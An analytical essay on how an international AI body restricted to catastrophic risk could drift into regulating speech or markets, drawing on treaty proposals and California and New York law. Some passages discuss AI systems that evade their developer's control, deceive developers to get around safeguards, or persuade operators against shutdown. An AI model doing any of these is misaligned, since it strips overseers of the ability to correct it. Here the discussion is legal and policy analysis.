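# How an International AI Body Limited to Catastrophic Risk Could Drift into Regulating Content or the Economy

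## A body limited to catastrophic AI risk, and what would count as drift

A catastrophe-only body is an international institution whose founding text limits it to AI risks of mass death, comparable destruction or loss of human control. As of late November 2026, nobody has founded one. But companies, researchers and heads of government have outlined international AI institutions since 2023, and some of the outlines include a promise that the body would deal only with catastrophes and leave everything else, including what AI systems may say and who may sell them, to national governments.

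The worry about that promise is drift, the movement of a body's work beyond the subject its founders agreed on. Drift can happen by formal amendment, by reinterpretation of the existing text, or through practice that no one stops. Most of the concern is about drift into regulating content or the economy. Content regulation means rules on what AI systems may say or what information people may publish or receive. Economic regulation means rules on prices, market entry, market power, or the allocation of production and trade. Governments disagree about both far more than they disagree about whether to prevent human extinction, which is a good reason for founders to leave them out.

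### The proposals

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out an early and unusually explicit version of this idea. They wrote that the world would probably end up needing something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for AI systems far beyond human ability. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the processing power used to train or run AI models). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

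They said the agency should work on existential risk and leave alone issues that belong to individual countries, such as "defining what an AI should be allowed to say". They wanted models below the threshold to stay free of licences and audits, and they warned against weakening that focus by holding much weaker technology to similar standards.

The limit explicitly protects speech but not markets, so readers have to infer that prices and competition are also left to individual countries. The same post suggests a collective agreement, backed by the new organization, to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, which would cap what the leading companies may produce. The three also say that people around the world should democratically decide the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, though they didn't yet know how to design the mechanism. Those bounds surely include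 some of what an AI says. These passages don't make the proposal incoherent, since the democratic mechanism needn't be the agency, but even this short post leaves the limit unclear on both speech and markets.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a far more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an example treaty with commentary. Under Article I, each party undertakes not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and not to permit activities that materially advance toward it. Much depends on how the draft defines superintelligence and on its limits on training compute. But the draft has a single purpose,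 and Article I contains nothing about speech or prices.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members and room for others later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the verification. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because the agreement can respond faster when fewer parties are needed to modify it. They would allow changes to the numerical thresholds after entry into force, leave much of the detail to annexes, and let the research restrictions grow to cover other approaches to building AI if those began to look like routes to superintelligence. This flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but it also gives very few people control over a lot of later rule-making.

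The proposal with the most political weight is also the least detailed. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. And UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews'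 *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call is not binding and, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, it founds no agency and specifies no thresholds.

The wording of the appeal that presidents and prime ministers signed would not limit that institution to catastrophic risk. The leaders wrote of "serious risks to safety and security", which is a much wider class than mass death, and they coupled oversight with a concern that the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits should not widen. They did not reserve the regulation of speech or markets to states, and they left out the promise that OpenAI spelled out in 2023. These omissions shouldn't be given too much weight, since a one-page appeal isn't a statute.

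Twenty-two leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and listed the major ones that had not signed: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Nine more countries signed later, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but in late October the American and Chinese leaders still had not. Scher and colleagues regard those two governments as essential to any deal.

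On 13 October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a narrower body. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes two jobs for it: setting standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks, and keeping a registry of significant security incidents involving such systems. That mandate would leave very little room for regulating speech or prices.

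### Where the diplomacy stood in late November 2026

The United States and China have been talking to each other instead. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify. The dialogue's name doesn't narrow its scope much either, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, whereas OpenAI used "superintelligence" for a special class of dangerous system.

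By 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The written statements from the talks don't include that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent's remarks also leave it unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session. The two governments have announced no standing staff or voting rule, and the dialogue doesn't yet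 have a mandate it could exceed.

The other tracks are busier and looser. On 9 November France launched a "Paris call for AI safety and security". Its signatories included Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten AI companies that committed to some independent testing and to early warnings, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments did not sign that one either. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next scheduled meetings are an informal plenary of the UN General Assembly on 15 December and a Global Dialogue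 on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

### What a narrow mandate buys

An organization's mandate is the tasks and powers that its founding text or its members' later decisions give it. A state that joins a body with binding powers gives up some sovereignty, meaning some of its right to make the final decision at home. How great a sacrifice this is depends on how many decisions move to the body and how likely the government is to lose the ones it cares about.

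States share the goal of preventing AI catastrophes, because no government gains from an engineered pandemic or from AI systems that nobody can control. They do disagree over how likely these events are and who should bear the cost of preventing them. On speech, they often don't share a goal, and a rule on political falsehood that suits one government may be illegal or intolerable in another country. Market rules benefit one country's companies at the expense of another's. Limiting the body to catastrophic risk therefore excludes the decisions that a state is most likely to lose and that would hurt it most.

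A narrow mandate also makes intrusive measures easier for states to accept. Scher and colleagues want inspectors with physical access to chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers, and they concede that a government could abuse these arrangements. Their main reply is that a race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of concentrated power, but they also list a narrow scope of authority as a safeguard. A state might let foreign inspectors into its most sensitive data centres if they may look for only one thing, but it would be very unlikely to do so for a general AI regulator.

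It's uncertain how far this argument will persuade the governments that matter. VOA reported that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That is an objection to international regulation of any scope, so narrowing the mandate doesn't answer it. But the same administration agreed to discuss incidents and testing with China, so it does seem willing to cooperate on something small.

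Governments also have to price what the body may become. Suppose an official puts the chance of drift into speech or markets at 5 percent in any given year (the number is invented, and so is the assumption that each year is independent). Over twenty years the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or nearly two in three. At 1 percent a year it would be about 18 percent. Scher and colleagues think their halt might have to last for decades, so a modest yearly risk can eat up most of what the promise of narrowness was worth. A right to leave would cap the loss, if leaving were cheap. Under their Article I it wouldn't be, because states outside the agreement lose access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

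### Whether narrowness can last

Sceptics can find their first piece of evidence in the MIRI draft itself. Scher and colleagues observe that a halt would also help against mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so people with no fear of rogue AI might support it. Appealing to these people is good coalition-building, but they will expect the body to serve their own reasons for joining. The commentary adds that world leaders may wish to lift the restrictions only after progress on unemployment and power concentration. If founders took up that suggestion, somebody would have to judge whether governments had dealt with unemployment before large training runs could resume. Strictly, this wouldn't be drift, because the founders would have agreed to a body that was never limited to catastrophic risk.

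The Barbados summit on AI safety shows the same pull. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI processors for poorer countries, and Guterres spoke of a transfer of power from states to a small number of companies. French President Emmanuel Macron argued by video that access to markets should be conditional on agreement to the principles of the Paris call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. These concerns are legitimate, but they are economic, and participants raised them openly. The summit had no narrow mandate to breach, so this is evidence only of demand for a wider agenda.

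Defenders of a narrow body have decent replies. A council of two can't decide anything without both members, and it's difficult to picture Washington and Beijing agreeing on a common rule for political speech. States that want such rules can also make them elsewhere, starting with their own parliaments. The threshold offers some protection too. A cheap model far below the frontier can write propaganda perfectly well, so a body with authority over only the largest systems would make a poor censor. To police disinformation, it would first have to extend its authority to small models, which everyone would see.

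These replies are strongest for a body with few members and a high threshold, but neither condition looks permanent. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow and the thresholds to change. The threshold argument is also much weaker for economic regulation than for speech, because the largest systems and the chips behind them are the most commercially valuable. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Any body that gained a say over who may hold such chips would be involved in that contest, even if its founding text limited it to catastrophic risk.

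### The parts through which drift can pass

An international organization's founding text contains a mandate clause, which sets out the organization's tasks and powers. OpenAI's sentence about existential risk could become one with some legal redrafting. Someone would then have to apply the clause to facts its drafters never saw, and words like "catastrophic" or "serious" can be read narrowly or broadly.

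The member assembly, the meeting of all member states, sits above the clause and typically approves the budget and the programme of work. It can add a new subject without amending the founding text. For example, it might ask for a study of AI and elections, then fund a unit to continue it. The voting rule determines how many members must agree. Under unanimity a single state can block the change, whereas under majority voting the outcome depends on who has joined since the founding. MIRI's Executive Council would give much of this power to a small group, so a majority would be unlikely to push through a wider remit at first, but two governments could easily strike a private bargain.

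The secretariat, the body's permanent staff, drafts the guidance, designs the tests and decides what goes into a report, and member states mostly see the finished product. Evaluators who test whether a model helps with bioweapons might add questions on political bias because they are already testing the model and the extra questions take little effort. The body's work would then have expanded slightly beyond catastrophic risk without a vote.

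Finally, the amendment procedure sets the rules for changing the founding text. Some treaties require each state to ratify a change before it binds that state. Others allow opt-out amendments, which bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. The difference matters because governments are busy, and a government that misses an opt-out deadline is bound by the change.

### Telling drift from growth

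Bodies change all the time, mostly in ways the sceptics don't fear. Widening is drift into a new subject. A body founded to test whether models help people build weapons would widen if it began to rule on AI-written election falsehoods. Deepening means gaining stronger or more intrusive powers over the original subject. The same body would deepen if it went from reading companies' own safety reports to sending inspectors into their data centres. Deepening can take a great deal of sovereignty from a state, but it doesn't by itself extend the body's powers to speech or markets. MIRI's provision for extending research restrictions to new approaches to AI counts as deepening because its aim is still to prevent superintelligence, though it looks like widening at first.

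A safety measure can also have large economic effects without being economic regulation. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, an AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a reported bypass of their safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days. If that commercial effect made the directive economic regulation, nearly every safety rule would be economic regulation too, including the pre-deployment tests that a catastrophe-only body would exist to run. A better test is the reason for the decision. A body that keeps a model off the market because it helps people make pathogens is regulating safety, but it would be regulating the economy if its reason were that the model's maker already had too many customers. The distinction is harder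 to draw when a body has to ration something scarce, because any way of sharing it out favors some parties over others.

Three questions sort most cases. Did the subject change? Did binding power follow? Did the affected states consent?

If the subject stayed the same, the case is deepening at most. If the subject changed but the body gained no binding power, it has published reports or advice that states can ignore, which may or may not lead to binding power later. Binding power means that a state or company must comply or face a consequence, such as losing access to chips. Consent is a matter of degree. A state that ratified the change clearly consented. A state that let an opt-out deadline pass consented only formally, and a state that lost a vote agreed only to the voting rule, perhaps decades earlier and under a different government.

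Macron's suggestion is a fair test case. A rule that only companies accepting certain safety principles may sell in a market regulates market entry, so the subject would arguably have changed, although the justification is still safety. But he made the suggestion in a video message, which binds nobody, and the question of consent hasn't come up, so it isn't drift. It would start to look like drift if an international safety body adopted the condition and later added principles unrelated to safety.

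The third question is about how bad a case of drift is for the states concerned, and the answer doesn't change whether it counts as drift. Suppose every member of a catastrophe-only body ratifies a protocol giving it authority over AI-generated political falsehoods. The amendment is lawful, and the members may be right to want it. The work has still moved beyond the subject the founders agreed on, and a state whose legislature voted to join because the body would never regulate speech now belongs to one that does.

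## Stretching the word "catastrophic" to cover disinformation and social harm

The founders of a body limited to catastrophic risk would have to define "catastrophe", and all of the body's powers would depend on that definition. If the definition were broad enough to include a wave of false election stories, the body would gain authority over speech without an amendment and perhaps without a vote.

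Such a definition can widen in four ways. It can come to include new kinds of harm, so that deaths in a riot count along with deaths from an engineered virus. The threshold for deaths or damage can fall. The required causal link between the AI and the harm can weaken from "caused" to "contributed to". And the power to decide these questions can pass from the states that signed the text to a council or an agency.

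No international AI body has a definition to test yet, but California and New York have each written one into law, and the MIRI draft contains a very different one. The state laws are imperfect evidence because a legislature can amend a statute far more easily than countries can amend a treaty. They still show which words drafters choose when they want to regulate only extreme risks, and how those words changed between versions.

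### The definitions

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. The definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

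- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The list doesn't include political lies or discrimination. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts the law's subject with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". The only deception on the list is theft by false pretense, which could cover a model that lies to take people's money but not one that lies to change their votes.

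New York's RAISE Act has had two definitions of the harm it covers. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a note by the law firm Hunton, summarizes the bill the legislature first passed, which addressed "critical harm". That term meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either a weapon of the kinds California lists or the model's own conduct. The conduct had to occur with no meaningful human intervention, and it had to be something that would be a crime under New York's Penal Code. Nearly any serious crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, as did soliciting or abetting one. The New York State Senate's text of the bill required the harm to be "caused or materially enabled by" the developer's activities with the model.

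Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought New York into line with California. They replaced "critical harm" with California's term, "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended definition matches California's almost word for word, although the New York State Senate's text adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

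In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence, which they want to prevent, as an AI so far beyond human cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The draft relies on this definition rather than one of catastrophic risk. A system can meet the superintelligence definition before anyone has died, and causing sixty deaths, or sixty thousand, wouldn't be enough to qualify.

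| Text | Kind of harm | Size | Link between AI and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Weapon of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; loss of control | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "materially contribute" |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Weapon of mass destruction; unsupervised conduct matching a wide range of crimes | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "caused or materially enabled" |
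| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with share-price losses left out | "materially contribute" |
| MIRI draft | Destruction of humanity | Everyone | The system "could plan and successfully execute" it |

The EU AI Act uses the phrase "systemic risk" rather than "catastrophic risk". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the Act applies it to general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at $10^{26}$, and MIRI would ban training above $10^{24}$. Thresholds like these identify models without specifying which of their harms count.

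The word "systemic" is also ambiguous. It can describe a class of very large models, but elsewhere in the same paper, Scholefield and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks to the labour market, the environment and global equality, all of which they leave out of their proposed safety treaty. Founders who want a narrow body would do well to avoid the word, because it can refer to the social and economic harms that a catastrophe-only body is supposed to leave alone.

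### How the wording has moved so far

California and New York both lowered the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic while they were writing their laws. A California State Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier version of SB 53, put the threshold at more than 100 people. A later Assembly analysis put it at more than 50, where it stayed. New York then lowered its threshold from 100 or more to more than 50 when it adopted California's wording. Both legislatures were writing laws about extreme risks, and both cut the threshold by about half. This suggests that the threshold has no natural level, since nothing about AI makes 51 casualties catastrophic but not 49.

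The money threshold will fall even if nobody touches it, because the definition has no adjustment for inflation. At 3 percent inflation (an assumed rate), $1 billion in twenty years' time will buy what

$$\frac{\$1\ \text{billion}}{1.03^{20}} \approx \$0.55\ \text{billion}$$

buys today. MIRI's halt might last for decades, so a treaty that copied this threshold would cover events of roughly half the original size by then. This would not bring in disinformation by itself, but it would make every other stretch a little easier. A rumour that causes a bank run or a market panic is much likelier to do $1 billion of damage than to kill 50 people. New York closed part of that route when it excluded losses in the value of shares. California's definition of property covers "tangible or intangible property" and contains no such exception.

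The list of harms, by contrast, narrowed from a large part of New York's penal code to four named crimes plus cyberattacks, although New York also added loss of control. The original bill would also have had more serious consequences, because it prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act mostly requires developers to publish, report and register. The definition shrank on its most important point within four months of the governor's signature, which is a counterexample to the claim that definitions of catastrophe only ever grow.

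Part of the explanation is probably that the wide version would have imposed costs on identifiable companies, and that Hochul had a narrower California text to copy. An international body might have neither advantage. Its founders would be writing the first text of its kind, with no narrower one to copy. If somebody later stretched that text to cover political lies, the people harmed might be scattered, unpopular or living under governments that welcomed the change.

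### Sixty deaths after an election

A hypothetical case shows how much individual words matter. Suppose someone instructs an AI agent built on a frontier model to run an election disinformation campaign. The agent invents a story about burned ballots, spreads it through thousands of fake accounts and rewrites it to suit each reader. No person checks the posts. Riots follow in four cities, and 60 people die.

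The 60 deaths exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but they must also arise from "a single incident". If the campaign is the incident, all 60 count together, but if the riot in each of the four cities is a separate incident, perhaps none caused more than 50 deaths. A regulator who wanted the law to apply would naturally choose the first reading, while a developer who wanted to avoid it would choose the second.

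The causal link comes next, and "materially contribute" makes it quite easy to establish. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance of riots without the campaign and a 30 percent chance with it, and that the campaign never prevented a riot that would otherwise have happened. Then, given that riots did follow, the probability that they would not have happened without the campaign is

$$\frac{0.30-0.20}{0.30}=\frac{1}{3}$$

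so the campaign probably wasn't the cause, in the sense that the riots would more likely than not have happened anyway. A court that required proof of causation on the balance of probabilities would have to reject the claim. But an increase of half in the chance of a deadly riot could plausibly be a material contribution. The numbers are invented, and in a real case nobody would know them, which leaves even more room for judgement.

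The definition also concerns risk, so a developer has to consider the possibility of a riot before one happens. The harm must be "foreseeable". This condition is hard to meet the first time a campaign of this kind turns deadly, but very easy to meet afterward because everyone has seen it happen.

SB 53 doesn't cover this case because inventing a story about ballots isn't on its list of things the model must have done, such as helping with a weapon or committing murder, assault, extortion or theft. The amended RAISE Act excludes it for the same reason. Both laws also count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but that provision doesn't cover deceiving the public.

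Two items on the list could still cover this case. One is "cyberattack", which neither state's definitions section defines. Most people would call it a cyberattack if the agent broke into real accounts to spread its story. If it only opened fake accounts, an official might still try to call that an attack on an information system. That reading is strained, but the statutory definitions don't rule it out.

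The other phrase is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If the person who launched the campaign tried to stop it and the agent carried on, the case involves loss of control and fits the definition, even though the harm came from speech. A more troubling case is one where the company forbids election lies, but a user gets around the safeguards and the model produces them. The natural reading is that the user evaded the developer's control. If a regulator decided that the model had evaded it, though, any forbidden output could count as a loss of control once the casualties were high enough, and the company's content policy would help determine what counts as a catastrophe.

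Both laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This makes sense for weapons, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. But the exclusion gives less protection than it seems to against stretching the laws to cover disinformation, because it would apply to old rumours that a model repeated but not to new ones it made up.

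The original RAISE bill would have been much more likely to cover this case. Sixty deaths fall short of 100 casualties, but the bill also counted serious injuries, and riots that kill 60 people would very probably injure another 40 badly. A lawyer could then search the whole Penal Code for a matching crime, such as inciting people to violence, and could also argue that the model had solicited the rioters' own crimes. If the argument succeeded, the prohibition on deployment would apply, and the state would be using a law about weapons and rogue AI to keep a model off the market because of text it might generate about an election. Replacing the broad reference to crimes with a short list that includes assault and extortion did more to exclude speech than any change in the number of deaths required could have done.

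MIRI's draft reaches a different answer. The agent that ran the campaign couldn't destroy humanity, so it isn't superintelligence, and the riots are irrelevant. But if a developer trains an AI without the technical body's authorization and in violation of the limits on training, the draft requires everyone to presume that the developer was trying to create superintelligence. So if the model behind the campaign came from an unauthorized training run of $2\times10^{24}$ operations, its maker would be in serious trouble because of the training run, regardless of what the model wrote.

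### What the presumption does

The presumption deliberately widens the draft's central term. Under the draft, a company that trains an ordinary customer-service chatbot above the limit would count as trying to build superintelligence, even though it has no intention of building anything that could kill everyone. The clause has no provision for rebutting the presumption.

Scher and colleagues have a reasonable case for this. They would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computing power as a proxy. A rule that required proof of intent would also be nearly useless against a secret project, whose managers could always claim to be working on something harmless. The presumption is also limited, because it applies only when both conditions hold.

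The presumption could still apply to training runs smaller than the headline limit. The draft bans training above $10^{24}$ operations, but it also requires a government to report runs above $10^{22}$ and get approval before they start. If "limits" includes this requirement, an unreported run just over a hundredth of the banned size would trigger the presumption. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do a run of $10^{22}$ operations in around a week. Most hobbyists could not afford those chips, but a small company or a university laboratory easily could.

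The draft allows member states to take protective actions, which can include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, when there is credible evidence that someone is carrying out activities "aimed at" superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and the presumption establishes that aim. Under the safeguards Scher and colleagues propose, states should use this power only as a last resort, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. A body with a definition like this could be very intrusive without regulating disinformation. In the previous section's terms, the risk is much more of deepening than of widening.

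### Who gets to change the words

SB 53 leaves most of the early decisions to the companies. Each large developer sets and publishes its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which companies the law covers ("frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"), but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it gives officials no occasion to revisit which harms the law covers.

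The split is sensible, and founders of an international body could copy it. Computing thresholds go out of date quickly and need regular review, while the definition of a catastrophe doesn't need an annual update. But the legislature's opening statement of purposes is broader than its definition. It mentions protecting consumers and suggests that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". These references don't create any powers, but officials and judges often look to a text's stated purposes when its words are unclear. A reference to competition in a treaty's preamble would therefore help anyone who later wanted the body to address market power.

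New York gives its officials more discretion. From 2028, an office within the Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. A regulation can't contradict the statute, so the office couldn't use one to add election lies to the list of harms. It could more plausibly define "cyberattack", since the legislature didn't.

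Changing this definition would quickly affect many duties that refer to it. In both states, catastrophic risk determines what a developer's published framework must cover, what the developer must assess before releasing a model, and part of what it must report as an incident. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the term grew to include harm from disinformation, a company that publicly played down its model's effect on elections might be breaking the law. The change would affect the developer's own speech sooner than its model's output, because both statutes mainly require disclosure and don't prescribe that output.

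MIRI's draft gives the technical body wide authority over details. It can propose changes to technical definitions, and its head, the Director-General, can immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The draft is vaguer about "dangerous AI activities", a term that the technical body's work may elaborate and modify, but these activities must still substantially increase the risk of superintelligence. The Director-General can't use the emergency power to change the definition of superintelligence.

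A web version of the same proposal, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, keeps the definition and the presumption but replaces the council of two with a council of fifteen that decides most things by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attend and all vote, six can keep a Director-General's change to the boundaries of restricted research in force beyond the thirty days, even if the United States and China object. Article II has the same wording in both versions, but states should feel much less protected by it in the web version.

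Scher and colleagues explain why tight, locked definitions could fail. An agreement that banned only machine learning, for example, might encourage researchers to pursue another approach to AI that fell outside the definition and was just as dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a broad definition of AI, though they admit it is possibly too broad and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers. Flexible definitions are harder to evade, but they make it easier for the body's mandate to drift. The best compromise is probably to let officials adjust the technical means, such as computing thresholds, but require every state's consent to change the harm that the body exists to prevent.

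### Speech that a narrow body would restrict from the start

MIRI's draft would also restrict what people may publish, even if no one stretched the meaning of "catastrophic". Article VIII divides sensitive research into "controlled" and "banned" categories. Governments would have to stop banned research and could not assist, encourage or share it, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The categories cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips. A professor who published a much more efficient training algorithm could violate these rules.

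This is content regulation by any ordinary definition, but it isn't drift, because the founders would have agreed to it. One precedent is the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all data on making atomic weapons from the moment anyone produced it and left officials to decide what to release. Scher and colleagues note that private citizens can create such data, even by accident, and that the constitutional question this raises has never been settled.

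Article VIII of the draft covers only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. That would include a paper on hiding chips from inspectors, but not a newspaper article claiming that the inspectors were corrupt, even if the article was false and damaged public confidence in them, because it isn't research. Even so, the body would have a division that decides every day what people may publish and can change the categories of research it restricts as conditions change. A state that fears censorship might reasonably worry more about such a body than about one that had never restricted publication.

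### Persuasion as a safety problem

Disinformation would most plausibly enter a catastrophe-only body's work through concerns about persuasive AI, which people who worry about extinction have good reasons to hold. This route doesn't depend on riots or on a strained reading of "cyberattack".

Scholefield and colleagues illustrate how close catastrophic risk is to disinformation and social harm. Their paper opens with the possible "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" and proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the development of a model whose risks were unacceptable. Their list of risks includes AI-generated fake content, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and they count bias among the malfunctions. They probably didn't mean that an institute should halt a model for writing convincing fake news. But if institutes can act on "unacceptable"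 risk and fake content is a listed risk, any institute could interpret the treaty that way.

MIRI's researchers are more careful. They also mention that propaganda could help a government concentrate power, but they think humanity could probably survive that, and they distinguish it from a permanent loss of control, which they think humanity could not survive. Their draft is built around the second danger. A founding text that states this distinction is harder to stretch than one that lists all serious risks together.

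Even a body that drew the line would want to test for persuasion, because a system that can talk its operators out of shutting it down is harder to control. Scholefield and colleagues cite a list of dangerous capabilities that includes "persuasion & manipulation" and political strategy, and note that the *International AI Safety Report* associates persuasion with loss of control.

A body could end up regulating political speech through a series of sensible decisions. Its evaluators need to measure persuasion, and changes in people's political opinions are convenient to measure. If a new model scores very highly, the evaluators might treat the score as a warning sign and ask the developer to lower it. The easiest way to do that is to train the model to avoid arguing about politics. The body would then have changed what an AI system will say about elections without changing its definition of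 catastrophic risk.

The weak step is inferring danger from a test score. Scholefield and colleagues stress that evaluation is an immature science, and that small changes in how testers phrase a question can significantly change the results. They also report an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Moving voters' opinions by a few points is very different from persuading a trained engineer to hand over control of a data centre. Evaluators who wanted to stay within a narrow mandate could test that kind of persuasion directly, with operators instructed to resist.

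Some proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review would put the burden of proof on developers, requiring them to provide affirmative evidence that a model is safe, on the ground that regulators can't anticipate every danger. That rule is defensible for bioweapons, where a company can at least try to show that its model gives no useful help. For disinformation, it would be close to impossible to satisfy, since any model that writes fluent prose can also write disinformation. A body that required such evidence and included fake content in its list of harms would have grounds to stop almost any language model it chose.

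## Reusing evaluation and compute data for competition policy

A body that enforced even the narrowest definition of catastrophe would have to collect a lot of information, and much of it would interest officials who don't work on catastrophes. For example, a list of who owns the world's advanced AI chips would be very useful to competition authorities, the agencies that can block mergers and punish companies for abusing market power.

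Function creep is the use of data or a system for a purpose other than the one that justified its creation. It doesn't require any change to the founding text. The body's files could be used in a merger case even if the definition of catastrophic risk stayed the same.

### From a safety file to a competition case

A chip registry would probably be the most commercially revealing file. It would record how many AI chips each owner has, what type they are and which buildings they are in. Inspectors would need it to notice missing chips, which could be in use for a secret training run. But it would also show which companies are expanding, which have stalled and how much each depends on one supplier.

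The body would also hold declarations of training runs. Under the advance reporting in MIRI's draft, the technical body would know roughly when each company planned to train its next model and how big the run would be. Evaluation results would show what unreleased models can do, and competitors and investors would pay for that information. Incident reports would be less useful to a competition authority because they mostly describe failures, though a detailed one might name customers or reveal how many people use a product.

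For the data to be used in competition policy, the body first has to share them. It can do so through an informal request or a legal gateway, which is a provision that allows or requires one authority to pass information to another. An economist then has to infer something about market power from the data. Finally, a competition authority has to open a case and prove it with evidence that a court will accept.

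Informal requests are harder to guard against than they sound. A national competition official might ask a colleague on the body's council for the figures, or ask the secretariat for totals only. In a small market, even totals can reveal individual companies' figures. If only two companies run large clusters in a country and the body publishes the national total, each company can subtract its own chips and learn exactly how many its rival has. This could weaken competition, because companies that can watch each other's capacity find it easier to avoid competing hard.

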